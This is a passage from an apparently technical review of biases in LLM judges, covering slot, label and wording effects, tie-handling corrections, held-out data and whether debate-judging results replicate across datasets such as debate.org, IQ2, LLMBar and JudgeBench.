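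Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separate these sources more formally. They gave the judge many equivalent wordings of the same prompt, used both orders with each wording, and repeated every call. Take two verdicts on the same pair of answers, each with a randomly chosen wording and order. The probability that they differ splits into four parts:

> disagreement = wording + order + interaction + call noise

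The interaction is the part of the order effect that varies with the wording. Call noise is the probability that two identical calls disagree.

With few calls per prompt, the measured wording effect includes some call noise, because equivalent prompts still produce slightly different samples. For *K* wordings and *R* calls per wording and order, the average excess in the measured effect is (*K* − 1)/(2*KR*) times the call noise. Feng and colleagues used 48 wordings and four calls. Qwen3.6-27B had a call noise of 0.354 at temperature 1, so the excess was 47/384 × 0.354 ≈ 0.043, about four times the actual wording effect.

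| Qwen3.6-27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call noise | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording effect, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Wording effect, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order effect | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Lowering the temperature to zero made repeated calls almost perfectly consistent but more than tripled the order effect. A simple model in which temperature divides the log-odds can explain the increase. A judge that picks the first slot 70% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it about 99% of the time at 0.2, because its underlying preference is the same but its choices are less random. Gemma 4 31B's order effect rose only from 0.058 to 0.063, so the size of the change depends on the judge.

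### Class balance

Liu, Liu and He also tested GPT-3.5 on 1,500 debates drawn in their natural proportions, where Con wins about 60% of the time. The table compares the effects with those from the balanced set, measured as the change in Con's share of wins in percentage points.

| Change | Labels | Balanced set | Natural proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con always second instead of shuffled | A/B | 4.7 | 5.1 |
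| Con always second instead of shuffled | P/C | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| Con always second instead of shuffled | 1/−1 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Con always second instead of shuffled | Pro/Con | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Con labelled B instead of A | A/B | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Con labelled −1 instead of 1 | 1/−1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Con labelled "Con" instead of "Pro" | Pro/Con | 11.6 | 19.1 |

(The table leaves out the exchange of P and C because one of its published rows adds up to 1,552 debates, more than the sample contained.)

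Most of the effects barely changed, so balancing the classes did not produce them. But both samples come from the same website and may share some debates, so this is a robustness check rather than a replication.

The natural sample is much worse for judging whether the verdicts lean toward one side overall. GPT-3.5's preference for "B" helped produce an apparent match with the audience, which gave Con about 60% of the wins. With shuffled slots, GPT-3.5 gave Con 59% of the wins when Pro was labeled A and Con was labeled B, but only 49% when the letters were swapped.

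Even 60% is the wrong benchmark. GPT-3.5 was right about 82% of the time. If its errors were equally likely whichever side had won, Con's expected share would be:

> 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.18 ≈ 0.56

With natural proportions, random errors pull the share toward 50%, which can look like a lean toward Pro, whereas in a balanced set they leave it at 50%. Natural proportions also made Llama 2 70B look like a better judge than it was. It was right 65.7% of the time on this sample, but always naming the closing side would have been right slightly more often.

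### Option order in scoring rubrics

A judge that scores a single text has no candidates to swap, but its prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, which makes choosing a score like answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models on four datasets by changing the order of that list. They used ten orders of a five-point scale, with each score appearing twice in every position. A judge without position bias should therefore choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

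GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position in 23–28% of cases, depending on the dataset, while Gemma 3 27B chose the last in 25–31%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked reference points at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third, more than any other prompt tested.

Averaging over the ten orders improved agreement with human ratings, mainly for the strongly biased judges. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement, while using three different orders gave 70%.

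Ranking four candidate texts by their average score over ten orders, instead of their score in one fixed order, changed the top candidate on 15–41% of prompts. Bias may not explain all of these changes, because single scores from 1 to 5 often tie and averaging breaks the ties. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which is almost unbiased, the top candidate changed on 21–38% of prompts.

When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, a criterion's position in the list also significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in the average score was 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Correcting for the order of the scores does not reduce this effect.

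### Unseen by the analyst or unseen by the model

Data can be "held out" in two senses. The texts may be new to the analyst, which is the sense used so far, or new to the model, meaning that they were not in its training data. Each sense addresses a different problem, and a dataset can easily be held out in one sense but not the other.

The *Guardian* articles date from July to October 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models that Zarei and colleagues used, so the models had not been trained on them. But the researchers used all 200 articles to compare their judging protocols, which left none for testing the best one. The result is unlikely to be luck, because they compared only a handful of protocols and the same one performed best in every setting. A new batch of articles would still give a better estimate of the improvement.

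With a well-known benchmark, the usual problem is that the judge may have been trained on the data the analyst held out. An analyst can set aside a quarter of MT-Bench, but its questions have been online since 2023. The debates in the study by Liu, Liu and He come from a collection published in 2019, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them, possibly along with the audience's votes. A judge that has memorized who won will look more accurate than it is. It may also look less biased, since a verdict based on memory won't change when the two sides swap positions.

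A claim about how a judge will treat new debates should be tested on debates that were not in the model's training data and were not used to form the claim. The simplest way to get them is to collect debates from after the model's training cutoff and set some aside before looking at any results.

### Splitting by motion

How the analyst splits the data matters as much as how much of it they hold out. Suppose we judge 1,300 debates with each of the four combinations of slot and label, which gives 5,200 verdicts, and hold out a random fifth of the verdicts. For any held-out verdict, the chance that the other three verdicts on the same debate are also held out is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the held-out verdicts would therefore have a near copy in the tuning data.

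Keeping each debate entirely in either the tuning or the held-out data fixes this but may not be enough. A debating site can have dozens of debates on whether God exists, with similar arguments in each. If the judge favors one side of that motion, it will probably do so in all of them, and a correction tuned on some will look good on the rest. The split should therefore keep all debates on the same motion together, even when the motion is worded differently.

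*Will the Judge Flip?* similarly keeps all comparisons on the same question together when dividing its JudgeBench data into training and test parts, because some questions appear more than once. Its MT-Bench data contain 30 comparisons for each of 80 questions. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because 30 comparisons on one question carry less information than 30 on different questions.

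### Fixing the prediction first

Held-out data lose their value if the analyst decides what counts as success after seeing the results. A useful prediction about a debate judge would specify the model and prompt, the direction of the bias, the smallest effect that counts, the treatment of ties and the rule for excluding replies in the wrong format. Part of it might read: "On the held-out motions, Con's win rate will be at least 3 percentage points higher when its label comes second, with ties counted as half a win."

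The rule for handling invalid replies can change the sample considerably. *Will the Judge Flip?* kept only comparisons where all four judges gave valid replies in both orders, which left 1,802 of 2,400 on MT-Bench. Invalid replies from Llama 3.1 8B caused most of the exclusions. If the excluded comparisons were the harder ones, the flip rates could be too low.

Feng and colleagues specified several tests in advance. One was whether Qwen's sensitivity to wording would again rise at temperature zero, and it did, both on new items and with new wordings. Another test, of whether the prompt could change the judge's order effect, did not meet the criterion they had set. They intend to release the written plans with the paper. Norman and colleagues also stated hypotheses before their large audit of judges.

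### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Luck inflates the score of the best of twenty prompts, and it inflates the best score more when the search covers thousands. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched 4,480 judge configurations, combining 80 prompts, seven models, four temperatures and a choice between using one order and averaging two.

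To save money, they first tried every configuration on a ninth of the comparisons, then the best third of the configurations on a third of the comparisons, and finally the best ninth of the configurations on all the comparisons. They chose among them by how often a judge agreed with human votes and how much it cost.

If all 4,480 configurations were equally good and their measured agreement differed only by independent sampling errors, the best would still appear to beat the average by about 3.6 standard errors. With agreement near 50%, that is roughly 9 percentage points for 400 comparisons and about 2 for 6,500. The inflation would be smaller in a real search, because many configurations share a model or most of a prompt and so their errors are not fully independent.

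Salinas and colleagues report that the judges they selected outperformed earlier ones on several other test datasets. This is good evidence about the judges' agreement with people, but not about their bias. In the scaling experiments, judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. If human voters prefer longer answers, selecting judges for agreement with their votes can favour judges with the same preference. Testing on another set of human votes won't reveal this bias if those voters also preferred longer answers.

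*Will the Judge Flip?* describes a simple classifier trained to predict, from a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict, whether the verdict would flip if the two answers were swapped. The classifier's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen flipping pair as more likely to flip than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance. On held-out JudgeBench questions, it scored 0.62–0.85 across four judges. The researchers then refitted it on all of JudgeBench and applied it unchanged to MT-Bench, where it scored 0.69–0.85.

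The classifier ranked pairs by flip risk equally well on JudgeBench and MT-Bench, but the flip rates differed. Qwen3 8B flipped on 37% of JudgeBench pairs and 17% of MT-Bench pairs, so using the JudgeBench rate to estimate the MT-Bench rate would overstate it by about a factor of two.

A method's reported gain also depends on what it is compared with. Feng and colleagues used calls on 40 items to choose whether a judge should answer once or take a vote over four calls. On 120 new items, the chosen method beat the rejected one by an average of 5.9 percentage points across five settings. In a later analysis of eight settings, it beat always making a single call by only 0.9 points. The second figure is more useful to someone who already makes a single call and is deciding whether the extra measurements are worthwhile.

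### A correction that failed on LLMBar

A correction can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Soumik tested the most common correction for position bias, which is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

Soumik tried this on 400 MT-Bench pairs and on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives agreement with the reference verdicts.

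| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

All five judges did slightly better on MT-Bench, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. All five did worse on LLMBar. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama lost between 6.5 and 11.1 points, and their losses remained significant after the correction.

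Soumik blames the ties, and the scoring rule supports this. A tie counts as correct only if the reference is also a tie. On MT-Bench, 24% of the reference verdicts are ties, so turning a contradictory pair of verdicts into a tie can fix an error. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, which leaves four possibilities:

| First order | Second order | Result after correction | Effect on the score |
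|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | none |
| Right | Wrong | Tie, counted as wrong | loss |
| Wrong | Right | Tie, counted as wrong | none |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | none |

No row shows a gain. Apart from random differences between calls, the correction could only lower LLMBar scores or leave them unchanged, however good the judge was. The losses are therefore not evidence that seeing both orders made the judges worse at telling good answers from bad.

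Breaking each tie with a coin toss would give the average accuracy of the two orders. If GPT-4o was equally accurate in both, that would bring its accuracy back to about 73%. We can't confirm this from the paper because the published verdict counts cover MT-Bench but not LLMBar, but the individual verdicts that Soumik released should make it easy to check.

Feng and colleagues measured the same effect directly by having Qwen judge each pair four times, twice in each order. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero lowered accuracy by 1.9 points when a two-to-two split counted as no decision, but raised it by 8.0 points when a coin toss broke the split. Both estimates are uncertain, but the two rules were applied to the same calls, so the gap of 9.8 points comes entirely from the tie rule. Across five sets of results at temperature zero, Qwen split two to two 929 times, and in 905 of those cases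 all four calls had picked the answer shown first. Position bias therefore produced nearly all of these ties, which the no-decision rule scored as errors.

Holding out some of the MT-Bench pairs would not have revealed this problem to Soumik, because those pairs would also have included many reference ties. A better prompt does not fix it either. When Soumik combined the two orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Llama's score rose 4.5 points on MT-Bench and fell 13 on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning in a single order, which has no rule for turning disagreements into ties, did not lower any judge's score on either benchmark. It raised Claude's score by 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar.

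## Repeating the test on a second debate dataset

The failed correction on LLMBar does not show whether a bias itself carries over to new data. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating their debate.org experiments with GPT-4 on IQ2, a collection of public debates with a live audience. Every effect they measured had the same direction on both datasets, and they describe the results as consistent, but the sizes of the effects differed. GPT-4's preferences for the second slot and for the letter B were so much stronger on IQ2 that in some layouts they determined nearly every verdict.

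### Fifty-two spoken debates

The IQ2 (Intelligence Squared) transcripts come from *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), a study of 108 American debates held between 2006 and 2015. They differ from the debate.org texts in almost every respect.

| | debate.org | IQ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 1,300 debates | 52 debates |
| Average length | 1,575 words | 17,579 words |
| Form | Three to five written rounds, one speech per side in each | Spoken team debate with about 30 minutes of open discussion |
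| Last word | A full speech | Two minutes of final remarks |
| Winner | The side more voters found convincing | The side that gained more votes during the debate |
| Judges tested | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

The IQ2 audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side whose share grows more wins. If Pro goes from 60% to 62% and Con from 20% to 38%, Con wins, although most of the audience still supports Pro. GPT-4 is asked only for "the winner", so its answer may differ from the official result even if it judged the arguments correctly.

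GPT-3.5 could process only 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, too few for most of the transcripts. Leaving out the moderator and the audience would have cut the average transcript to 12,801 words, but Liu and colleagues kept them because parts of the conversation would not have made sense without them.

The balanced set is small because Con both closed and won in only 13 of the 108 debates. The researchers drew 13 debates for each combination of closing side and winning side and left the other 56 unused. They published percentages and counts for IQ2, but no significance tests. The tests, margins of error and sample sizes below are new calculations from those figures.

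### Slot and label

For the letters A and B, the researchers tested all four combinations of slot and label on the same 52 debates. The table shows how often GPT-4 named Con the winner. The audience had named Con the winner in 26 of the debates.

| | Con listed second | Con listed first |
|---|---|---|
| **Con labelled B** | 94.2% (49 debates) | 34.6% (18) |
| **Con labelled A** | 34.6% (18) | 3.8% (2) |

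The two mixed layouts gave the same total, so the average effects of slot and label have the same size:

> (94.2 + 34.6) / 2 − (34.6 + 3.8) / 2 ≈ 45 percentage points

On debate.org, the corresponding effects for GPT-4 were about 7 points for the slot and 2.5 for the label. Con was always labelled B in that slot comparison, so the closest match on IQ2 is the top row alone, where the slot moved Con's share by 60 points.

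The debates themselves had little effect on the verdicts in two of the layouts, as counting letters instead of sides shows. GPT-4 answered "B" in 99 of 104 verdicts when the instruction listed A before B, and in exactly half when it listed B before A. Its preference for the option listed second and its preference for the letter B reinforced each other in the usual alphabetical order and cancelled out in the reverse order.

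GPT-4 would have been of little use as a judge with the most natural layout, which puts Pro first as A and Con second as B. The paper doesn't report accuracy on IQ2, but with this layout it can't have been above 56% (29 of 52 debates). GPT-4 picked Con in 49 debates and Con won only 26, so at best it was right about those 26 and the three it gave to Pro. On debate.org, its accuracy with the same letters was 84.5%.

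An ordinary swap test, which exchanges slots and letters together, would have detected this bias. That exchange took Con from 49 wins to 2, so the winner changed in at least 47 of the 52 debates, a flip rate of at least 90%. But the test would not have shown that the slot and the letter contributed equally.

Random variation can't explain shifts this large. McNemar's test needs the number of debates that changed in each direction, and the paper gives only totals, but the totals set limits. With Con labelled B, listing it second instead of first raised its wins from 18 to 49. GPT-4 gave only three debates to Pro in the second of these layouts, so at most three can have moved from Con to Pro, against 34 the other way. Even then the test statistic would be:

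> χ² = (34 − 3)² / (34 + 3) ≈ 26

This is far above 10.8, the threshold for p < 0.001. With Con labelled A, the least favourable split is 18 to 2, which gives 12.8. The label comparisons use the same totals, so they give the same results.

The researchers also tried the labels 1 and −1, always listing Con second. Con won 34 debates when labelled −1 and 22 when labelled 1, a difference of 23 percentage points, compared with 12 points on debate.org. The difference is significant at the 5% level unless Con won 13 or more debates only when labelled 1. It is probably significant, because only 11 of the 177 verdicts that changed on debate.org changed in that direction.

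On debate.org, GPT-4 preferred −1 over 1 about five times as strongly as it preferred B over A. On IQ2, with Con listed second, its preference for B was stronger, at 60 points compared with 23 for −1. Someone who chose the letters because they showed less bias on debate.org would therefore have chosen the more biased pair for IQ2.

### Why the effects might be larger

One possible reason is that GPT-4 judged the IQ2 debates to be closer, so a bias could change more of the verdicts. On IQ2, changing the slot moved the log-odds of a Con verdict by about 3 on average. In a debate that GPT-4 judged even, that shift would raise Con's chance from 18% to 82%. In a debate with log-odds of 5 in Con's favour, it would raise the chance only from 97% to nearly 100%. The same shift in log-odds could therefore produce a small effect on debate.org and a large one on IQ2.

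Closeness alone doesn't explain all the results, though, because it should have enlarged the slot and label effects by roughly similar factors. The slot effect grew about sixfold and the preference for B about eighteenfold, but the preference for −1 only doubled.

The length and form of the transcripts may also have made it hard to keep track of which side each speaker was on. A debate.org text has six to ten labelled speeches. According to *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, an IQ2 debate has an average of 117 turns by the debaters, plus those of the moderator and audience. A judge that can't match the letters to the sides can't report its verdict, however clear that verdict is, and may default to the letter it generally favours.

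Khan and colleagues found some evidence that longer debates are harder for weak judges. In their debates about short stories, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate for up to six. But their speeches were limited to 150 words, so six rounds contain at most 1,800 words, about a tenth of the length of an IQ2 transcript.

The IQ2 verdicts still depended partly on the sides themselves. In each of the two mixed layouts, where slot and label favoured opposite sides, Pro won 34 of the 52 debates, whichever letter it had. If GPT-4 had chosen by letter and slot alone, a Pro majority in one layout would have become a Con majority in the other. The totals don't show whether GPT-4 was following the arguments or simply favouring Pro.

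### A second version of GPT-4

The judge may also have changed. Liu and colleagues name the model they used for debate.org as gpt-4-1106-preview, but for IQ2 they say only that they used GPT-4 "with a 32k token limit".

This description doesn't fit the debate.org model. OpenAI announced gpt-4-1106-preview with a limit of 128,000 tokens. A separate model, gpt-4-32k, had a limit of 32,768 tokens, according to Microsoft's *gpt-4-32k* page. The straightforward reading is that the researchers used two versions, but they may have used the same model for both datasets and misstated its limit.

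If so, the IQ2 test changed both the judge and the dataset, and either could explain the jump from 7 points to 45. One extra run could have separated the two explanations. For example, gpt-4-1106-preview could have judged the 52 IQ2 debates, since it could read transcripts several times as long. The four layouts would have taken 208 calls. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of June 2025 for gpt-4-32k and March 2026 for gpt-4-1106-preview, so that run is no longer possible through OpenAI's own service. A researcher could still run one current model on both sets of debates, which would show whether the dataset matters for that model, but not what caused the jump in 2024.

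A limit of 32,768 tokens would also be too small for any transcript longer than about 24,500 words, since English text usually has about four tokens for every three words. The average transcript would fit, at about 23,000 tokens. The paper doesn't mention shortening any transcripts, but cutting the end off an overlong one would have removed the closing remarks, which the test of speaking order depends on.

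### The closing side

For the speaking-order effect, Liu and colleagues report only the labels 1 and −1, with Con as −1 and listed second.

| | GPT-4 chose Pro | GPT-4 chose Con |
|---|---|---|
| Pro closed (26 debates) | 11 | 15 |
| Con closed (26 debates) | 7 | 19 |

Con won 73% of the debates it closed and 58% of the others. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 favours the closing side on IQ2, as it did on debate.org.

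The numbers are too small to support this. If the closing side made no difference, we would expect the 34 verdicts for Con to divide into 17 and 17, and the 18 for Pro into 9 and 9. Each of the four counts differs from that by 2. The chi-square test squares these differences and divides them by the expected counts:

> χ² = 4/17 + 4/17 + 4/9 + 4/9 ≈ 1.36

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 24% of the time (p ≈ 0.24). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −10 to +41 points, so these debates are compatible with a strong preference for the last speaker, no preference, or a modest preference for the first.

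Fifty-two debates could never have settled the matter. On debate.org, GPT-4 chose Con in 362 of 648 debates that Pro closed and 411 of 649 that Con closed, or 55.9% and 63.3%, a gap of 7.5 points. A standard formula gives the number of debates needed in each group to detect a gap of this size with 80% probability at the 5% significance level:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.559 × 0.441 + 0.633 × 0.367) / 0.0746² ≈ 670

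That makes about 1,340 debates, twelve times the whole IQ2 collection. The debate.org set, with about 650 in each group, was almost exactly the size needed. With 26 IQ2 debates in each group, a true gap of 7.5 points would reach significance less than 10% of the time, and only a gap of nearly 40 points would have a good chance of doing so. Using all 108 debates would barely help. If GPT-4 judges accurately, its verdicts would vary less within the balanced groups, which could make the effect a little easier to detect, but not enough to change the conclusion.

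The last speech also makes up less of the debate on IQ2. It lasts two minutes, or about 300 words, which is under 2% of the average transcript. On debate.org, the last of six to ten speeches makes up 10–17% of the text if all are equally long. Even with more debates, IQ2 would therefore test a weaker form of the advantage of speaking last.

### Three standards for a replication

Whether the debate.org results replicated depends on the standard used. The loosest requires the effect to have the same sign on the new data. A stricter one requires it to be statistically significant again. The third requires its size to be compatible with the original, meaning that the two estimates differ by no more than their uncertainty allows. The table applies all three standards to GPT-4, with effects in percentage points and 95% margins of error.

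| Effect | debate.org | IQ2 | Same sign | Significant again | Compatible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second slot (A/B labels) | 7 ± 2 | 45 ± 15 | yes | yes | no |
| B over A | 2.5 ± 1 | 45 ± 15 | yes | yes | no |
| −1 over 1 | 12 ± 2 | 23 ± 11 to 25 | yes | probably | yes |
| Closing side (1/−1 labels) | 7.5 ± 5 | 15 ± 26 | yes | no | yes |

(Most of the IQ2 margins depend on how many debates moved in each direction. The first two rows use the largest margin the totals allow, and the third gives the range.)

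All four effects have the same sign, but this is much stronger evidence for the first two than for the last. The IQ2 gap would have the expected sign about half the time if the closing side had no effect, and about 71% of the time if the true gap were 7.5 points, so seeing that sign hardly helps to tell the two possibilities apart.

Statistical significance depends partly on sample size. The closing-side effect is not significant on IQ2, but a real effect as large as the one on debate.org would nearly always have missed significance there too, so this result is no evidence that the effect is absent. The effects of the slot and the letter B are large enough to be clearly significant even with 52 debates.

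The size standard reverses the results. The slot and the letter B fail it, since their estimates on the two datasets differ by about 40 points and the margin on that difference is at most 16. The closing side passes, but only because its margin is so wide that any IQ2 gap from about −19 to +34 points would have been compatible with 7.5. Passing on size is therefore weak evidence unless the margin is narrow enough to have allowed a failure. The preference for −1 falls in between, with a difference of 11 points and a margin of at least 12.

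The standard that matters depends on the claim. The IQ2 results support the claim that GPT-4 preferred the second slot and the letter B when it judged debates with this prompt, but they contradict the claim that these preferences amount to 7 and 2.5 points. Subtracting the slot effect estimated on debate.org from Con's results on IQ2 would have removed about a sixth of the bias.

### Other debates, other tests

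Three other debate studies seem to offer further replications, though their tests overlap with the one on debate.org to very different degrees. Khan and colleagues swapped the two debaters and varied the length of their arguments. *Debate-to-Detect*, the misinformation system, reversed the speaking order and replaced the names of the sides. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate debate speeches.

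| Study | What the researchers changed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, IQ2 | Slot and label, separately | The same slot and label biases |
| Liu and colleagues, IQ2 | Nothing; they compared debates by closing side | A weaker form of the speaking-order effect |
| Khan and colleagues | Slot, label and speaking order together | The sum of the three |
| Khan and colleagues | The number of words each debater should write | Length and content together |
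| *Debate-to-Detect* | Speaking order | Speaking order in a whole system, not in the judge alone |
| *Debate-to-Detect* | Both side names, for new ones | Sensitivity to wording |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Neither slot nor label | None of these biases |

### Debates about short stories

The debates of Khan and colleagues are about science-fiction stories from a reading test called QuALITY. Each question has a known correct answer, so no audience vote is needed.

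Debater A always argues for answer A, which is listed first, and also speaks first in every round. Swapping the debaters therefore changes the list position, the letter and the speaking order together, so opposite biases can cancel out.

Unlike debaters on debate.org, however, these debaters write each round at the same time, so researchers can reverse the order of the finished speeches without breaking any reply. The debaters' instructions also leave out the letters and the opponent's name, so nothing in the speeches reveals the original order. Khan and colleagues could have used the same transcripts to vary slot, letter and speaking order one at a time.

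They measured position bias as the change in the judge's accuracy after the swap, using 47 questions. GPT-3.5 had the largest bias. GPT-4 Turbo was about as biased as human judges, except when the judges had to guess without any debate, where the humans were more biased. The version of GPT-4 Turbo was gpt-4-1106-preview, which also judged the debate.org texts, so this is close to a test of the same judge on new debates, though with a different prompt.

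The direction of the bias is less clear. The researchers give the example of choosing A whichever argument has that letter. They also tried GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and its bias was so strong that it always predicted A. On debate.org and IQ2, GPT-4 preferred B. These results don't contradict each other, because the base model is a different judge, but the study doesn't support a general preference for B or the second slot.

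Khan and colleagues also looked at GPT-4 Turbo's confidence when the swap reversed its verdict. They expected it to be near 50%, since a close decision should be the easiest to reverse. Average confidence was lower in these cases, but in 25% of cases (apparently of the reversals, not of all debates) it was over 98%.

A confidence of 98% corresponds to log-odds of 3.9, so switching from 98% confidence in one debater to 98% in the other is a shift of 7.8, more than enough to overturn a clear preference. The equivalent shift on IQ2, from Con first as A to Con second as B, was about 6. The model from the debate.org study could therefore produce order effects as large as those on IQ2, at least in some debates, so a change of GPT-4 version isn't needed to explain the IQ2 effects.

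The researchers handled position bias by averaging the judge's accuracy over both orders. A judge that always answered "A" would then score 50%, however often the correct answer was A.

To study length, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words and compete on 291 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The debaters' Elo ratings, a chess-style score based on wins and losses, rose with word count. Khan and colleagues call this a verbosity bias, meaning the judge prefers long arguments even when they are worse.

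The tournament doesn't establish that by itself, because a debater with 300 words can make more points and quote more of the story. Quotations are the only evidence a judge has if it hasn't read the story. Padding an argument without adding quotations or claims would have been a better test.

The main experiments asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected anything outside 70–150 words. The system generated three candidates for every argument it needed and, if too few had an acceptable length, cut the long ones down. This limits the advantage of writing more, whether the judge favors length itself or the content that comes with it. Some bias is still possible because a 150-word argument can face a 70-word one.

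### Reversing the speakers in Debate-to-Detect

*Debate-to-Detect* stages a debate over whether a news item is real or fake, with GPT-4o in every role. One judge summarises the debate, and five others each score one criterion, such as factual accuracy or clarity, by dividing seven points between the sides. The side with more of the 35 points wins, and a tie is impossible.

The researchers tested 100 fake and 100 real items. Reversing the speaking order changed 12 of the 200 verdicts, and replacing "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed nine. They conclude that the system is robust to both kinds of bias.

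Reversing the order here produces a new debate. The debaters also choose their words partly at random, so some verdicts would probably have changed if the researchers had rerun the system in the original order, which they don't report doing. All 12 changes could be noise, and the judges themselves could be unaffected by the order.

They could also hide a bias of the size found on debate.org. The study doesn't report whether the changes favoured the side that had moved to the end. If all 12 did, that side gained 6 percentage points, close to GPT-4's gap of 7.5 on debate.org. The two papers would then be describing effects of about the same size as a significant bias in one case and robustness in the other.

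The scores don't rule this out. *Debate-to-Detect* counts a result as strongly consistent if the score changes by no more than 5 of the 35 points in either direction. If a bias moved two points from the first speaker to the last in every debate, reversing the order would change each side's score by four points, which is within the limit. The average signed change in the score would reveal such a bias, and the researchers must already have the data to calculate that average.

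The renaming test gave both sides new names in the debaters' and judges' prompts, whereas a test for lexical bias exchanges the two sides' labels. If GPT-4o preferred "Affirmative" to "Negative" as much as it preferred "Supporter" to "Skeptic", the verdicts would stay the same and the system would look unbiased. The nine changes show only that the choice between these two pairs of names mattered little, if at all.

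### Ratings of single speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 opening speeches, which the judges rated one at a time from 1 to 5. The prompt included no opponent, so the judges could not favour a speech for its position, its label or having the last word. A model's agreement with human ratings on this task therefore does not show whether it would favour B in a debate.

The speeches could still be useful for studying length. Each has ratings from 15 people, and the average speech has 614 words, so a researcher could check whether the gap between the model's ratings and the human ones grows with length. The analysis would have to compare speeches from the same source, because strong judge models rated some machine-written speeches, such as those by GPT-2, much lower than people did. If these speeches also tended to be shorter or longer than the human-written ones, lower ratings for their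 style would look like a length bias.

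## Following the same judges across datasets and model generations

The IQ2 test may have changed both the judge and the debates. To isolate the effect of new data, researchers have to run the same judge with the same prompt on several datasets. In the largest such test so far, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero.

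The three benchmarks test different kinds of judgment. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs with votes from human experts, often on matters of taste. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The audit measured agreement with the reference verdicts on all three. It reports flip rates for 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but it reports position bias only on MT-Bench and doesn't give the slot each judge favoured. Its results can therefore show whether flip rates are similar across the two datasets, but not whether a judge keeps favouring the same slot.

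The table covers 11 of the judges.

| Judge | Released | Built-in reasoning | Published bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | off | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | off | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | off | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | off | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
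| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | has none | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | has none | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | off | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | up to 128 tokens | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | on | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | on | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | off | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

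The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B did so more than three times as often. The rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance could explain these two drops, since 2% of JudgeBench is only seven or eight pairs, but it could not have hidden a doubling like those of several other judges.

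The likely reason is that JudgeBench is hard for some judges and easy for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer in about 96% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 66%. When a judge clearly prefers one answer, a slot effect rarely changes its choice. Across the 17 judges, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate on JudgeBench is about −0.89. Part of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. A judge that flips on 38% of pairs is right in only one order on each of those pairs, so its accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed 81%.

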